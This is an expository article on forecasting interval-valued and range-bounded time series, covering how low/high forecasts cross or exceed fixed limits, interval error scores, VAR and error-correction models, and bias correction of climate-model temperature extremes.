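# Forecasting interval-valued and range-bounded time series within their natural limits

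## Interval and bounded series, and how forecasts break their limits

In an interval-valued time series, each observation consists of two numbers for the same period, a lower bound and an upper bound. A weather station's daily minimum and maximum temperatures form such a series, and so do a share's lowest and highest prices each trading day. Other series have a single number per period that must stay within a known range. For example, the percentage of households with an internet connection cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100. Most standard forecasting models assume that a series can take any value, so they can forecast a minimum temperature above the maximum, or that 104% of households will have a connection.

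### Bounds, centre and range

Gonzalez-Rivera, Luo and Ruiz, in *Prediction regions for interval-valued time series*, write the series as pairs (L, U), with L ≤ U in every period. The centre, C = (L + U)/2, and the range, R = U − L, which cannot be negative, contain the same information. For example, a day with a low of 12°C and a high of 20°C has a centre of 16 and a range of 8. Subtracting half the range from the centre gives the low (16 − 4 = 12), and adding it gives the high (16 + 4 = 20). If the low equals the high, the range is zero and the interval is a single point.

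Papers use different names for the half-range, (U − L)/2. Arroyo, González-Rivera and Maté call it the radius in *Forecasting with Interval and Histogram Data*, while Tian, Qin and Hu (2025) call it the range in *A model-free feature extraction procedure for interval-valued time series prediction*. Anyone comparing error figures across papers has to check whether they refer to the full range or the half-range, since the same forecast has half the error on the half-range.

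A crossing is a forecast whose lower bound L lies above its upper bound U, which means that its range R = U − L is negative. Forecasting the centre and range instead of the bounds therefore replaces a condition on two numbers, L ≤ U, with a condition on one, R ≥ 0. The single condition is often easier to handle, but the forecast must still satisfy it.

### Three kinds of limit

The order constraint requires the lower bound to be at most the upper bound, so the limit on each series changes with the value of the other. For example, a low of 19°C is possible on a day with a high of 25°C but impossible on a day with a high of 17°C.

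Fixed limits are known constants that a series can never pass. A percentage has two, 0 and 100, while a price or a sales volume usually has one, at zero. Some series have both fixed limits and the order constraint. The daily minimum and maximum of relative humidity must satisfy 0 ≤ L ≤ U ≤ 100, so the range cannot exceed twice the distance from the centre to the nearer limit. On a day with a centre of 90%, the range can be at most 20 points. A forecaster who only keeps the range positive and the centre below 100% could still predict a centre of 90% and a range of 30 points, which gives a maximum of 105%.

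Nesting is the requirement that some values lie between others. A stock's opening and closing prices, for example, must lie between the day's low and high. Tian and colleagues used data for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, that include all four prices. They forecast only the low and the high, so only the order constraint applied.

Directions are an exception because their upper bound can correctly be numerically below the lower one. Mohan, Nakhaei Rad and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued circular time series*, model wind direction at wind farms, where sensors store the minimum and maximum direction over short windows, for example every 10 minutes. If the wind swings anticlockwise from 350° to 10°, the ordinary formulas give a range of −340° and a centre of 180°, which points the opposite way. Mohan and colleagues instead measure the difference around the circle,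 which gives a width of 20° and a centre of 0°. They then divide the width by the full circle, so that their range is bounded between 0 and 1.

### Where interval data come from

Some intervals are recorded directly as a day's extremes, while analysts construct others from finer records. Xiong, Bao and Hu (2014), in *Interval Forecasting of Electricity Demand*, started with hourly demand in the Pennsylvania–New Jersey–Maryland electricity market between 2000 and 2011. For each hour of the day, they kept the lowest and highest demand of every month. Each month's roughly thirty readings for the tenth hour, for example, became one interval, so the twelve years gave 144 intervals for each hour of the day.

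Sometimes forecasters don't have access to the finer records. Gonzalez-Rivera and colleagues point to the US Energy Information Administration, which provides minimum and maximum retail electricity prices by state, and to the US Department of Agriculture, which provides low and high livestock prices. *Interval-valued time series models* develops an estimator for data like these livestock prices.

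A closing price describes the level of a market at one moment. The low and the high together carry information about both level and volatility, as Gonzalez-Rivera and colleagues argue, and they avoid the irregular spacing, strong within-day patterns and trading noise of a full transaction record. However, Beranger, Lin and Sisson (2018), in *New models for symbolic data analysis*, note that a sample's minimum and maximum are highly variable, which makes them a poor choice when the main aim is to locate the middle of the data. Sample quantiles may serve better. Arroyo and colleagues mention an interval from the 25% to the 75% quantile of the day's prices. Its lower bound must also not exceed its upper bound, and forecasts of the two can cross in the same way.

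### Symbolic data analysis

Much of the work on interval data belongs to a statistical tradition called symbolic data analysis. *Factor Analysis of Interval Data* (2017) dates this tradition to 1987, when the statistician Diday introduced the idea of symbolic data. *Constructing Likelihood Functions for Interval-valued Random Variables* (2016) credits the first systematic study of intervals to Moore, who had already used them in numerical analysis in 1966 to describe imprecise data.

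In symbolic data analysis, the unit of analysis is a summary, such as an interval, a list or a histogram, instead of an individual reading. Billard and Diday, in *Symbolic Data Analysis*, give the example of a credit card whose many transactions become a single entry, $10 to $982. An ordinary number a is the special case [a, a]. Unlike a single number, an interval has internal variation, which statistics for symbolic data have to take into account.

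Arroyo and colleagues set out the usual descriptive statistics for interval data, which assume that values spread uniformly within each interval. The mean is then the average of the centres. Their formula for the variance, rearranged, is the variance of the centres plus one twelfth of the average squared range. If the temperature runs from 12 to 20 on each of two days, the centres are identical, so the whole variance comes from inside the intervals and equals 8²/12, or about 5.3.

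Beranger and colleagues object to the assumption that readings are spread uniformly within an interval. When the interval's ends are the minimum and maximum of a set of readings, the readings between them are almost certainly not uniform, so conclusions that depend on uniformity are questionable. They also point out that a model of the summaries alone cannot predict the individual readings. Both objections are sound, but they matter less to a forecaster predicting the low and the high, since a model of those two numbers needs no assumption about the readings between them.

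### Observed intervals, prediction intervals and censored values

The notation [12, 20] is ambiguous, and so is the word "interval" in paper titles. In an interval-valued series, both numbers are observed values, such as a low temperature of 12 and a high of 20.

A prediction interval expresses uncertainty about one number. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, defines it as a lower and an upper limit between which a future value should lie with a stated probability. He distinguishes it from a confidence interval, which concerns a fixed but unknown parameter. For example, a forecaster might give 12 to 20 as the 95% prediction interval for tomorrow's noon temperature, and the single noon reading will fall inside or outside it. A wide prediction interval reflects poor knowledge, so a better model may narrow it. When an observed interval is wide, the temperature varied a lot during the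 day, and the forecaster should aim to predict that width correctly.

Tomorrow's low and high are both uncertain today. Because they are a pair, the natural way to express their uncertainty is as an area in the plane of lows and highs. A prediction region is such an area, meant to contain the future pair with a stated probability.

Search terms do not separate work on prediction intervals from work on interval-valued series. Chatfield uses "interval forecast" for a prediction interval, while Xiong and colleagues use "interval forecasting" for predicting an observed minimum and maximum. The method in *Convolutionally Low-Rank Models with Modified Quantile Regression for Interval Time Series Forecasting* (2026) produces prediction intervals for ordinary series with one value per period.

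A censored value is a single number that the analyst can place only within an interval. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* describes the standard medical case, in which a cancer returned at some date between the last clear scan and the first scan that showed it. The "interval regression" command in the statistical package Stata also takes a lower and an upper endpoint for each outcome, but it is designed for censored data and is the wrong tool for daily lows and highs. Survey incomes are a borderline case. Gonzalez-Rivera and colleagues list them among interval data, but a household's income in a given year is one number that the survey records only as a bracket.

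Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, generalize this division. They call an interval "ontic" when it is itself the thing of interest and "epistemic" when it describes incomplete knowledge of one value. The right variance depends on what the intervals mean. In the earlier example, two intervals both run from 12 to 20. On the ontic reading their variance, which measures how far the intervals differ from their average interval, is zero. On the epistemic reading each interval contains one unknown value, and the variance of the two values could be anything from 0, if they are equal, to 16, if one is 12 and the other 20. The uniform assumption of symbolic data analysis gave 5.3 for the same data.

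### How forecasts break the limits

Forecasts of a low and a high can cross when each is extended separately as a straight line. If the low rises by 2 degrees a day over four days and the high by half a degree a day, extending both trends will eventually put the forecast low above the forecast high.

| Day | Low | High | Centre | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 18.5 | 15.25 | 6.5 |
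| 3 | 14 | 19 | 16.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 19.5 | 17.75 | 3.5 |
| 5 (forecast) | 18 | 20 | 19 | 2 |
| 6 (forecast) | 20 | 20.5 | 20.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 (forecast) | 22 | 21 | 21.5 | −1 |

By day 7 the forecast low is a degree above the forecast high, although each line fits its four observations perfectly and neither forecast looks odd alone. Fitting trends to the centre and range instead gives exactly the same result, because the range falls by 1.5 a day and passes zero between days 6 and 7. Arroyo and colleagues warn that separate regressions for the lower and upper bounds, with no restriction linking them, can also give a fitted low above the fitted high, even within the sample.

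Random error can also cause crossings when the point forecasts are in the right order. On day 5 the forecast low is 18 and the forecast high is 20. If each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and roughly 8% of simulated pairs for that day have the low above the high. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they might when a warm front raises both bounds, the share drops to about 2%. Crossing is most likely when the range is small compared with the errors and the model ignores the link between the bounds.

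Forecasts break fixed limits in much the same way. Suppose a percentage is 82, 86, 90 and 94 in four successive years. A straight trend adds 4 points a year and gives 98 for the fifth year and 102 for the sixth. If the forecast error has a standard deviation of 2, the usual 95% prediction interval for the fifth year extends 1.96 × 2 on either side of 98, from 94.1 to 101.9, so it passes 100 a year before the point forecast does. Because this kind of interval is always symmetric around the forecast, part of it will lie beyond the limit whenever the series runs close enough to it.

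In an example from the forecasting company Nixtla's documentation for its TimeGPT model, the point forecast from a long series of real egg prices is a reasonable 67.3 for 2003, but the widest forecast interval runs from −86.2 to 220.9. Google added an option for limits to the forecasting tool in its BigQuery database because, according to *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025), forecasts in many uses fall outside the meaningful range, as when predicted demand for a product drops below zero.

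A limit needs attention only when it is binding, meaning that the unconstrained model or forecast would break it and so has to change. The zero limit on prices hardly ever binds in a one-day forecast for a share index in the thousands, but the order constraint on the index's daily low and high may bind often, because a quiet day's range can be close to zero.

### Ways of keeping forecasts inside the limits

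The simplest method is to forecast without constraints and then repair any invalid results, for example by swapping crossed bounds or cutting 102% back to 100%. *Constrained linear regression models for symbolic interval-valued variables* uses separate regressions to predict the centre and the range, and requires the coefficients of the range equation to be non-negative. Lin, in *The Econometric Analysis of Interval-valued Data and Adaptive Regression Splines*, builds the order of the two bounds into their probability model, which excludes errors that would make them cross. Han and colleagues, whose work Tian and colleagues review, model the interval as a single object and allow an "extended" interval in which the left bound may exceed the right. Gonzalez-Rivera and colleagues forecast the logarithm of the range, which can take any real value and always converts back to a positive range;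 related transformations also handle opening and closing prices. For a series x between fixed limits a and b, Hyndman (2014), in *Forecasting within limits*, forecasts log((x − a)/(b − x)), which has no limits, and converts the result back. Neural networks can also work with intervals directly. In the interval multilayer perceptron that Xiong and colleagues use as a benchmark, the inputs and outputs are intervals and the weights are ordinary numbers.

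## Scoring an interval forecast and fitting an unconstrained baseline

An interval forecast can be wrong in its centre, its range or both. Suppose a share's low and high on one day are [99, 103] and the forecast was [100, 105]. The forecast low is 1 too high and the high is 2 too high. The centre is therefore 1.5 too high (102.5 instead of 101) and the range is 1 too large (5 instead of 4). To compare methods, a forecaster has to combine such errors into one score, and different scores can favour different methods.

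### Distances between forecast and outcome

Subtracting the forecast interval from the actual one does not give a usable error. In interval arithmetic, the difference of two intervals is the smallest interval that contains every difference between a value in the first and a value in the second. In the example it runs from 99 − 105 = −6 to 103 − 100 = 3. Even a perfect forecast has an error on this definition, as Arroyo and colleagues show with [1, 2] − [1, 2] = [−1, 1]. They use a distance between the two intervals instead:

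D = √{[(L − L̂)² + (U − Û)²] / 2}

Here L̂ and Û are the forecast bounds. In the example, the distance is √[(1² + 2²)/2] = √2.5, or about 1.58. Calculating it from the errors of the centre and the half-range gives the same number, √(1.5² + 0.5²). Arroyo and colleagues call this distance D_K, but in work that models the interval as a single object, D_K refers to a wider family of distances.

The mean distance error averages these distances over all forecast periods. It can be the plain average, which resembles a mean absolute error, or the square root of the average squared distance, which resembles a root mean squared error. Maté (2021) notes in *Combining Interval Time Series Forecasts* that the square of the second version is the average of the two bounds' mean squared errors. With only one forecast, both versions equal the distance, 1.58.

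The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two absolute bound errors, which is 2 in the example. It also equals the centre error plus the half-range error (1.5 + 0.5), which is how *Exponential smoothing methods for interval time series* (Arroyo, Muñoz, Maté and Sarabia, 2007) computes it. The paper also gives the Ichino–Yaguchi distance, the average of the two absolute bound errors, which is 1.5 here.

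Whether an error of 1.58 is good depends on the series, so it helps to compare it with the error of a simple forecast, such as the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed interval. Theil's U divides a method's root mean squared error by that of the naive forecast, so a value below 1 means the method did better. Maté credits the interval version to *Holt's exponential smoothing and neural network models for forecasting interval-valued time series* (Maia and de Carvalho, 2011). If the previous day's interval in the example was [97, 100], the naive forecast has errors of 2 and 3, and U is √(5/13), or about 0.62.

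Maté's example uses the monthly low and high of General Electric's share price from January to July 2017. One forecasting method has a U of 0.84, so it beats the naive forecast, yet the naive forecast has the lower mean distance error. Both scores depend on the same squared errors, so they would rank the two forecasts the same way if they covered the same months. But U starts in February, the first month with a naive forecast, while the method's mean distance error also includes January, when its forecast of the low was off by $2.00 and its forecast of the high by $1.64. A forecaster should therefore score every method on the same periods.

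A related score, the interval average relative variance, compares a method with the series' average interval instead of its last one. For prices that drift, the average is such a poor forecast that almost any method scores well. Even the naive forecast scores 0.087 in Maté's example, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the average.

### Overlap scores and how they fail

The intervals [99, 103] and [100, 105] overlap from 100 to 103, a length of 3. Maté takes two measures of overlap from Rodrigues and Salish (2011), in *Modeling and Forecasting Interval Time Series with Threshold Models*. The coverage rate divides the overlap by the actual range, which gives 3/4 = 0.75. The efficiency rate divides it by the forecast range, which gives 3/5 = 0.60. A third measure, the overlap ratio, divides it by the total length that the two intervals cover together, here from 99 to 105, which gives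 3/6 = 0.50. (For a prediction region, "coverage" has another meaning: how often the future pair falls inside the region.)

The table compares six forecasts of the same actual interval, [99, 103].

| Forecast | Distance D | Hausdorff distance | Coverage rate | Efficiency rate | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [100, 105] | 1.58 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| [101, 105] | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
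| [51, 151] | 48 | 48 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| [104, 108] | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [204, 208] | 105 | 105 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low 102, high 100 | 3 | 3 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

If the actual interval is [99, 103], the forecast [51, 151] is useless but has full coverage. Its efficiency rate is low, but efficiency has the opposite weakness, because a tiny interval anywhere inside the actual one scores 1. Maté suggests averaging the two rates. The useless forecast then gets 0.52, slightly more than the 0.50 of [101, 105], which has the right width and is only 2 points too high. The overlap ratio correctly ranks [101, 105] higher. But coverage, efficiency and the overlap ratio are all 0 for both a near miss like [104, 108] and an absurd forecast like [204, 208].

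Crossings cause a worse problem. If the forecast low is 102 and the forecast high is 100, no value lies between them, so the forecast interval is empty and the efficiency rate is 0/0. Software may not catch this. A typical program computes the overlap as the smaller high minus the larger low, here 100 − 102 = −2, and divides it by the forecast range, also −2, which gives the crossed forecast a perfect efficiency of 1. The distances still work because they need only the two bound errors, so they suit any comparison that includes methods whose forecasts may cross. The coverage rate is also undefined on days when the actual low equals the actual high, because the actual range is then zero.

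### Preparing prices

Standard time-series models assume that a series is stationary, meaning that its average, its variance and its dependence on its own past do not change over time. Price levels violate this assumption because they are close to a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable change. These changes accumulate, so the variance keeps growing. Regressions on such series can mislead because two unrelated random walks often appear related.

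Cheung, Cheung and Wan (2008), in *A High-Low Model of Daily Stock Price Ranges*, tested the daily highs and lows of eight share indexes from Europe, Asia and the United States, using data from January 1991 to January 2003. They took logarithms first. For all sixteen series, their tests could not reject a unit root, the property that makes the effect of a shock permanent. The tests did reject it for the day-to-day changes and for all eight ranges. A forecaster can therefore model the range as it is, but has to do something about the levels. (The range in their paper is the log of the high minus the log of the low, roughly the percentage gap between them. The log-range, by contrast, is the logarithm of the range itself.)

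The usual remedy is to model changes instead of levels, but this destroys the interval form when the forecaster applies it to each bound separately. If the low rises from 95 to 98 and the high from 102 to 103, the changes are 3 and 1, and [3, 1] is not an interval. Measuring both bounds from the previous day's closing price, P, avoids this:

low return = (L − P)/P, high return = (U − P)/P

With a previous close of 100, the actual interval [99, 103] becomes [−1%, 3%] and the forecast [100, 105] becomes [0%, 5%]. Subtracting the previous close from both bounds and dividing by it cannot change their order, because the close is positive, so valid price intervals always become valid return intervals, and vice versa. The forecaster knows the previous close the evening before and can use it to convert a forecast return back into a price. For forecasts two or more days ahead, the conversion also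 requires a forecast of the closing price.

### The naive forecast, the VAR and the error-correction model

The naive forecast needs no estimation, and its bounds never cross because it repeats an interval that occurred. It is also hard to beat for share prices, because it is the best possible forecast if prices follow a random walk. For seasonal data, the equivalent is the interval from the same season a year earlier, such as last January's temperature range for this January.

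A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each bound from past values of both. With one lag, it is

Lₜ = k₁ + aLₜ₋₁ + bUₜ₋₁ + error

Uₜ = k₂ + cLₜ₋₁ + dUₜ₋₁ + error

The forecaster estimates each equation by least squares and can add more lags. This works for stationary pairs such as low and high returns or deseasonalized temperatures. The equations don't prevent the predicted low from exceeding the predicted high.

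Price levels need a variant, because the low and the high each wander without limit but stay close together. Economists call such series cointegrated. Cheung (2006), in *An Empirical Model of Daily Highs and Lows*, found this for three American share indexes, and Cheung and colleagues found it for all eight indexes they studied. The estimated long-run relation was almost one to one. For London's FTSE 100, for example, the stable combination was the high minus 1.009 times the low, which is nearly the range.

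An error-correction model uses this link by including yesterday's range in the equations for today's changes:

ΔUₜ = m₁ + g₁Rₜ₋₁ + terms in past changes of both bounds + error

ΔLₜ = m₂ + g₂Rₜ₋₁ + terms in past changes of both bounds + error

For the FTSE 100, Cheung and colleagues estimated g₁ at −0.060 and g₂ at 0.050. If yesterday's range was one percentage point wider, the model's forecast is therefore 0.06 points lower for today's high and 0.05 points higher for today's low, other things equal, and the extra range shrinks by about 11% a day. With the estimated constants, the range settles at about 1.4%, close to the index's average of 1.3%. The range term was statistically significant in eleven of the sixteen equations, including at least one of the two for every index. Four of the five exceptions were equations for the high, so lows seem to respond to the range more often than highs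 do. Cheung and colleagues don't explain this difference.

### Bounds or centre and range

The forecaster could also fit a VAR to the centre and range instead of the bounds. Arroyo, Espínola and Maté (2011), in *Different Approaches to Forecast Interval Time Series*, show that the two VARs are equivalent, and the derivation is short. Since C = (L + U)/2 and R = U − L, averaging the two equations for the bounds gives an equation for the centre, and subtracting the first from the second gives one for the range. Replacing each past L with C − R/2 and each past U with C + R/2 then leaves only centres and ranges on the right-hand side:

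Cₜ = constant + ½(a + b + c + d)Cₜ₋₁ + ¼(b + d − a − c)Rₜ₋₁ + error

Rₜ = constant + (c + d − a − b)Cₜ₋₁ + ½(a + d − b − c)Rₜ₋₁ + error

For example, with a = 0.5, b = 0.3, c = 0.1, d = 0.8 and no constants, the equations for the bounds follow an interval of [12, 20] with a forecast low of 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 20 = 12 and a forecast high of 0.1 × 12 + 0.8 × 20 = 17.2. The centre was 16 and the range 8, so the other pair of equations forecasts a centre of 0.85 × 16 + 0.125 × 8 = 14.6 and a range of 0.1 × 16 + 0.45 × 8 = 5.2. These give the same interval, [12, 17.2].

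The equivalence also holds for fitted models, because any weighted sum of yesterday's low and high is also a weighted sum of yesterday's centre and range. Least squares therefore finds the same best fit from either pair. This holds for any number of lags, provided that every equation includes the same lags of both variables. As with straight trends, switching to centre and range does not make crossings any less likely.

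The same algebra turns the error-correction model into a VAR on the change in the centre and the level of the range, both of which are stationary. A model with three lagged changes in the bounds becomes one with three lags of the change in the centre and four of the range. Teles and Brito (2015), in *Modeling Interval Time Series with Space-Time Processes*, similarly start from a model of the bounds, derive the implied model for the centre and half-range, and apply it to daily wind speeds at several weather stations.

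The equivalence no longer holds when the forecaster fits separate equations, with the centre depending only on past centres and the range only on past ranges. *Forecasting models for interval-valued time series* (Maia, de Carvalho and Ludermir, 2008) fits one autoregressive, ARIMA or neural network model to the midpoints and another to the ranges. In the formulas above, this means that the coefficients on the past range in the centre equation and on the past centre in the range equation must be zero. Both are zero only if a = d and b = c, so the two bounds must have the same coefficient on their own past values and the same coefficient on each other's. Separate equations for the low and the high impose a different restriction, b = c = 0, so that neither bound depends on the other's past.

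A restriction leaves fewer coefficients to estimate, which can improve forecasts if the restriction is roughly true. In daily S&P 500 data, Arroyo and colleagues found that the first restriction held in only one direction. The range had no effect on the next change in the centre, but a rise in the centre tended to make the next day's range narrower. Separate equations would miss that effect.

### Interval smoothing and nearest neighbours

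Two other simple baselines treat the interval as a unit. Exponential smoothing forecasts the next interval as a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast:

next forecast = w × latest interval + (1 − w) × previous forecast, with w between 0 and 1

Since both weights are non-negative and both intervals are valid, the forecast's lower bound cannot exceed its upper bound. For ordinary numbers, textbooks often write the same rule as the previous forecast plus w times its error. Muñoz and Maté warn against this form for intervals because interval subtraction widens the result. If the previous forecast is [10, 12], the latest interval is [11, 13] and w is 0.5, the weighted average is [10.5, 12.5]. The error form gives [9.5, 13.5], which is twice as wide.

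The low, the high, the centre and the range all share one w, so the method cannot follow a fast-moving centre closely while smoothing a noisy range heavily. Muñoz and Maté add trends as a single number that shifts the whole interval, which also keeps the bounds in order. For seasons they tried both a shift and a full seasonal interval, using monthly temperatures in China from 1952 to 1988. Each interval ran from the coldest to the warmest of 60 weather stations, and they kept the last 148 months for testing. The mean Hausdorff distance was 3.45 degrees with the seasonal shift and 1.73 with the seasonal interval, against 2.43 for the seasonal naive forecast. The shift failed because the seasons also change the range, which is smaller in summer than in winter.

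Separate ARIMA models did best in this test. Their error was 1.55 when fitted to the lowest and highest temperatures and 1.54 when fitted to the centre and half-range. The choice of pair therefore hardly mattered here, even though separate models lack the cross-effects that make the two VARs equivalent. Muñoz and Maté still preferred methods that handle the interval as a whole, partly because separate models can produce invalid intervals. Interval smoothing also needed only three parameters, compared with eight for the ARIMA models.

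The nearest-neighbour method takes the last few intervals, finds the k most similar sequences in the history using the distance D, and averages the intervals that followed them. The average of valid intervals is valid, so this forecast's lower bound also cannot exceed its upper bound. The forecaster can weight the neighbours equally or give closer matches more weight.

A weighted average of forecasts from different methods also stays valid if the weights are non-negative. Maté combined the naive forecast of General Electric's monthly prices with a moving-average forecast. The best weights for the first half of 2017 lowered U to 0.77, but Maté chose them using the same six months, so the combination could not do worse than either method alone. For the second half, the best weights included a negative one, which could make the bounds cross. Maté used equal weights instead, and the combination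 did worse than the naive forecast, with a U of 1.13.

### Results for share indexes

Arroyo, Espínola and Maté compared two families of methods on two financial series. They fitted univariate and multivariate models to the bounds or to the centre and half-range, and they adapted exponential smoothing, nearest neighbours and a neural network to work with whole intervals. They found that the series were partly predictable, especially the range of the intervals.

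Arroyo and colleagues report a similar comparison for the daily low and high of the S&P 500. They estimated each model on six years of data and then forecast one day ahead in the period that followed. They did this for 2006, which was calm, and for the first nine months of 2008, which were turbulent. The VAR used the change in the centre and the half-range, and the error-correction model used the bounds. The table gives the mean distance error in index points and a test statistic, where higher values are stronger evidence that a method is better than the naive forecast.

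| Method | Error, 2006 | Test statistic, 2006 | Error, 2008 | Test statistic, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 6.61 | 2.86 | 15.74 | 2.67 |
| Error correction | 6.63 | 2.26 | 15.77 | 2.46 |
| Nearest neighbours, equal weights | 6.43 | 3.55 | 15.87 | 2.43 |
| Nearest neighbours, closer matches weighted more | 6.30 | 4.17 | 16.10 | 1.79 |
| Exponential smoothing | 6.70 | 5.05 | 16.27 | 1.15 |
| Naive | 7.06 | – | 16.55 | – |

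The VAR and the error-correction model perform almost identically, as expected from the algebra. Every method beats the naive forecast in both years, but only by 5% to 11% in 2006 and 2% to 5% in 2008. Smoothing is the weakest of the five methods in both years, and its advantage over the naive forecast in 2008 could easily be due to chance.

The gains look small partly because the score combines errors in the centre, which is hard to predict, with errors in the range, which is easier. In the estimation period, the VAR explained about 40% of the variation in the half-range but almost none of the variation in the centre. Errors in the centre are therefore a large part of the mean distance error whichever method the forecaster uses, and they can hide real differences in how well the methods predict the range. Reporting the centre and range errors separately, alongside the combined score, makes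 those differences visible.

Cheung and colleagues scored forecasts of the range itself, made one, two and four days ahead for their eight indexes on more than 300 trading days between January 2003 and June 2004. They compared an error-correction model with two simpler alternatives. One fitted separate autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) models to the changes in the high and the low, then calculated the range from the two forecasts. The other fitted an ARMA model to the range alone.

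The separate models for the high and the low had significantly larger squared errors than either alternative for every index and horizon. For the Dow Jones index one day ahead, the variance of the range error was 0.66 × 10⁻⁴ with separate models and 0.25 × 10⁻⁴ with error correction. The separate models ignore the link between the two bounds, so nothing in them pulls an unusually wide or narrow range back to normal.

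Error correction did not beat the simpler ARMA model of the range, however. Its errors were slightly smaller for the British and Taiwanese indexes, but not significantly. The ARMA model had smaller errors for the other six indexes, and the difference was significant in 7 of the 18 comparisons with an error-correction model that Cheung and colleagues estimated only once. They suspect that the short-run terms are unstable. When they re-estimated the model every day, the coefficients on the range stayed close to their original values, while those on past changes moved much more. Re-estimation improved the forecasts significantly for three indexes.

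Cheung and colleagues also counted how often each method correctly predicted whether the range would rise or fall. The error-correction and range models were right between 65% and 82% of the time, which they compare with the 50% expected from guessing. This benchmark is too easy, because even for independent random draws, predicting a fall after any value above the median and a rise after any value below it is right 75% of the time. The squared errors are better evidence that the models have skill.

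Error correction still has an advantage when the forecaster needs both the low and the high, which a model of the range alone cannot provide. It generally had a lower error variance than the separate models for both bounds, though the French and German highs were slight exceptions. For the FTSE 100, as the horizon grew from one day to four, the error variance of the high rose from 0.62 to 3.53 and that of the low from 0.73 to 4.01, but that of the range rose only from 0.32 to 0.38. The errors in the high and the low are mostly shared, because both come from the unpredictable movement of the market, and subtracting the low from the high cancels the shared error.

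Cheung and colleagues checked their estimated and forecast ranges and found that all were positive, so they left the model unconstrained.

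## Checking for crossed forecasts and repairing them afterwards

Cheung and colleagues found that every range was positive, but they checked only point forecasts. Many uses of a forecast also need simulated outcomes, which a forecaster produces by adding random errors to the point forecasts thousands of times. Some of these simulations can put the low above the high even when no point forecast does.

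### How often simulated futures cross

Suppose that the forecast range for a day is m and that its error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. A simulated range is negative when the error is below −m, so

probability of a crossing = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Only the ratio of m to s matters. The probability is 0.1% when the forecast range is three times s, 2.3% when it is twice s, and 16% when the two are equal. It reaches 50% when the forecast range is zero. The point forecast itself crosses only when m is negative, and by then more than half of the simulated futures cross too. A forecaster who looks only at point forecasts will miss every problem smaller than that.

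The easiest way to estimate s is to take the standard deviation of the model's past errors in the range, at the same horizon. It also follows from the errors in the two bounds:

s² = σ_L² + σ_U² − 2ρσ_Lσ_U

Here σ_L and σ_U are the standard deviations of the errors in the low and the high, and ρ is their correlation. A simulation that draws the two errors independently sets ρ to zero, which produces too many crossings if the real errors are positively correlated.

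A real low never exceeds the real high, so Φ(−m/s) measures a fault in the model. The formula is only approximate when errors in the range are skewed. A forecaster who simulates by resampling past errors can count the crossed pairs instead.

Narrow forecast ranges make crossings more likely because they lower m. If s is 1 degree on every day, a forecast range of 4 degrees gives almost no crossings (0.003%), but a range of 1 degree gives 16%. If one day in ten has the narrow range and the rest have the wide one, the overall rate is only 1.6%, but nearly all the crossings fall on the narrow-range days. The forecaster should therefore calculate the probability of a crossing separately for each day.

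Long horizons raise the risk of crossing because they increase s. Suppose the forecast range stays at 4 degrees, while the range error has a standard deviation of 1 degree one day ahead and accumulates like a random walk. The standard deviation is then 2 degrees after four days and 4 degrees after sixteen, so the crossing probability rises from 0.003% to 2.3% and then 16%. A model that pulls the range back to its normal level, such as Cheung and colleagues' error-correction model, avoids most of this increase.

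For a fixed limit, the distance from the forecast to the limit takes the place of m. A forecast of 98% with a standard deviation of 2 points is one standard deviation below 100, so 16% of simulated values exceed 100.

The size of the violations matters as well as their number. *Context is Key* (2024), a benchmark for forecasting with written information, averages the amount by which forecasts pass their limits, counting valid values as zero. If the upper limit is 100%, forecasts of 98% and 102% have an average violation of 1 percentage point. The same average works for crossings, with max(0, L̂ − Û) as the violation in each period. The average doesn't depend on the number of periods and is in the units of the data, so a forecaster can tell crossings of a hundredth of a degree from crossings of five degrees.

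### Crossed temperatures in climate models

Daily temperature is the best-documented case of crossing. Researchers often remove climate models' systematic errors, or biases, with quantile mapping, which replaces each simulated value with the observed value of the same rank. For example, it replaces the median of the simulated maxima for a given time of year with the median of the observed maxima for that time of year.

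In *Bias correcting climate model simulated daily temperature extremes with quantile mapping*, Thrasher, Maurer and colleagues (2012) applied quantile mapping separately to the daily maxima and minima of 17 climate simulations. For each calendar day, they ranked the values from the surrounding 31 days in every year from 1961 to 1980, a total of 620 values per variable. They then corrected the simulations for 1981–1999 and counted the days on which the corrected minimum exceeded the corrected maximum.

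Crossings occurred about 0.25% of the time on average, but they clustered at high latitudes and, in most simulations, between March and May. In the worst simulation, the worst area had crossings on almost 6% of days. At one grid cell north-east of Moscow, the corrected temperatures crossed on 198 of the 3,653 days of the 1980s. The average daily range was 3.4°C on those days, compared with 8.7°C over the whole decade.

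On 17 April 1983, for instance, the simulation for this cell had a maximum of 5.3°C and a minimum of 1.9°C. The climate model was too cold for both, but much more so for the minimum. Quantile mapping raised the maximum by 0.8 degrees to 6.1°C and the minimum by 9.7 degrees to 11.6°C, so the range went from a valid 3.4 degrees to −5.5 degrees. Each correction was reasonable for its own variable, but the two variables were corrected separately.

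To prevent crossings, Thrasher and colleagues correct the maximum and the daily range, then subtract the range from the maximum to get the minimum. The corrected range comes from the observed record, so it cannot be negative. Compared with correcting the minimum directly, this method reduced the root mean squared error of the minimum in 12 of the 17 simulations. Correcting the minimum and adding the range also prevents crossings, but it made the maximum less accurate in all 17.

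Thrasher and colleagues report that their remedy reduces error by an average of 7% for the minimum and 15% for the maximum, relative to separate correction. The figure for the maximum cannot be right as described, because both methods correct the maximum in the same way. The count of 12 out of 17 is therefore safer evidence than the percentages.

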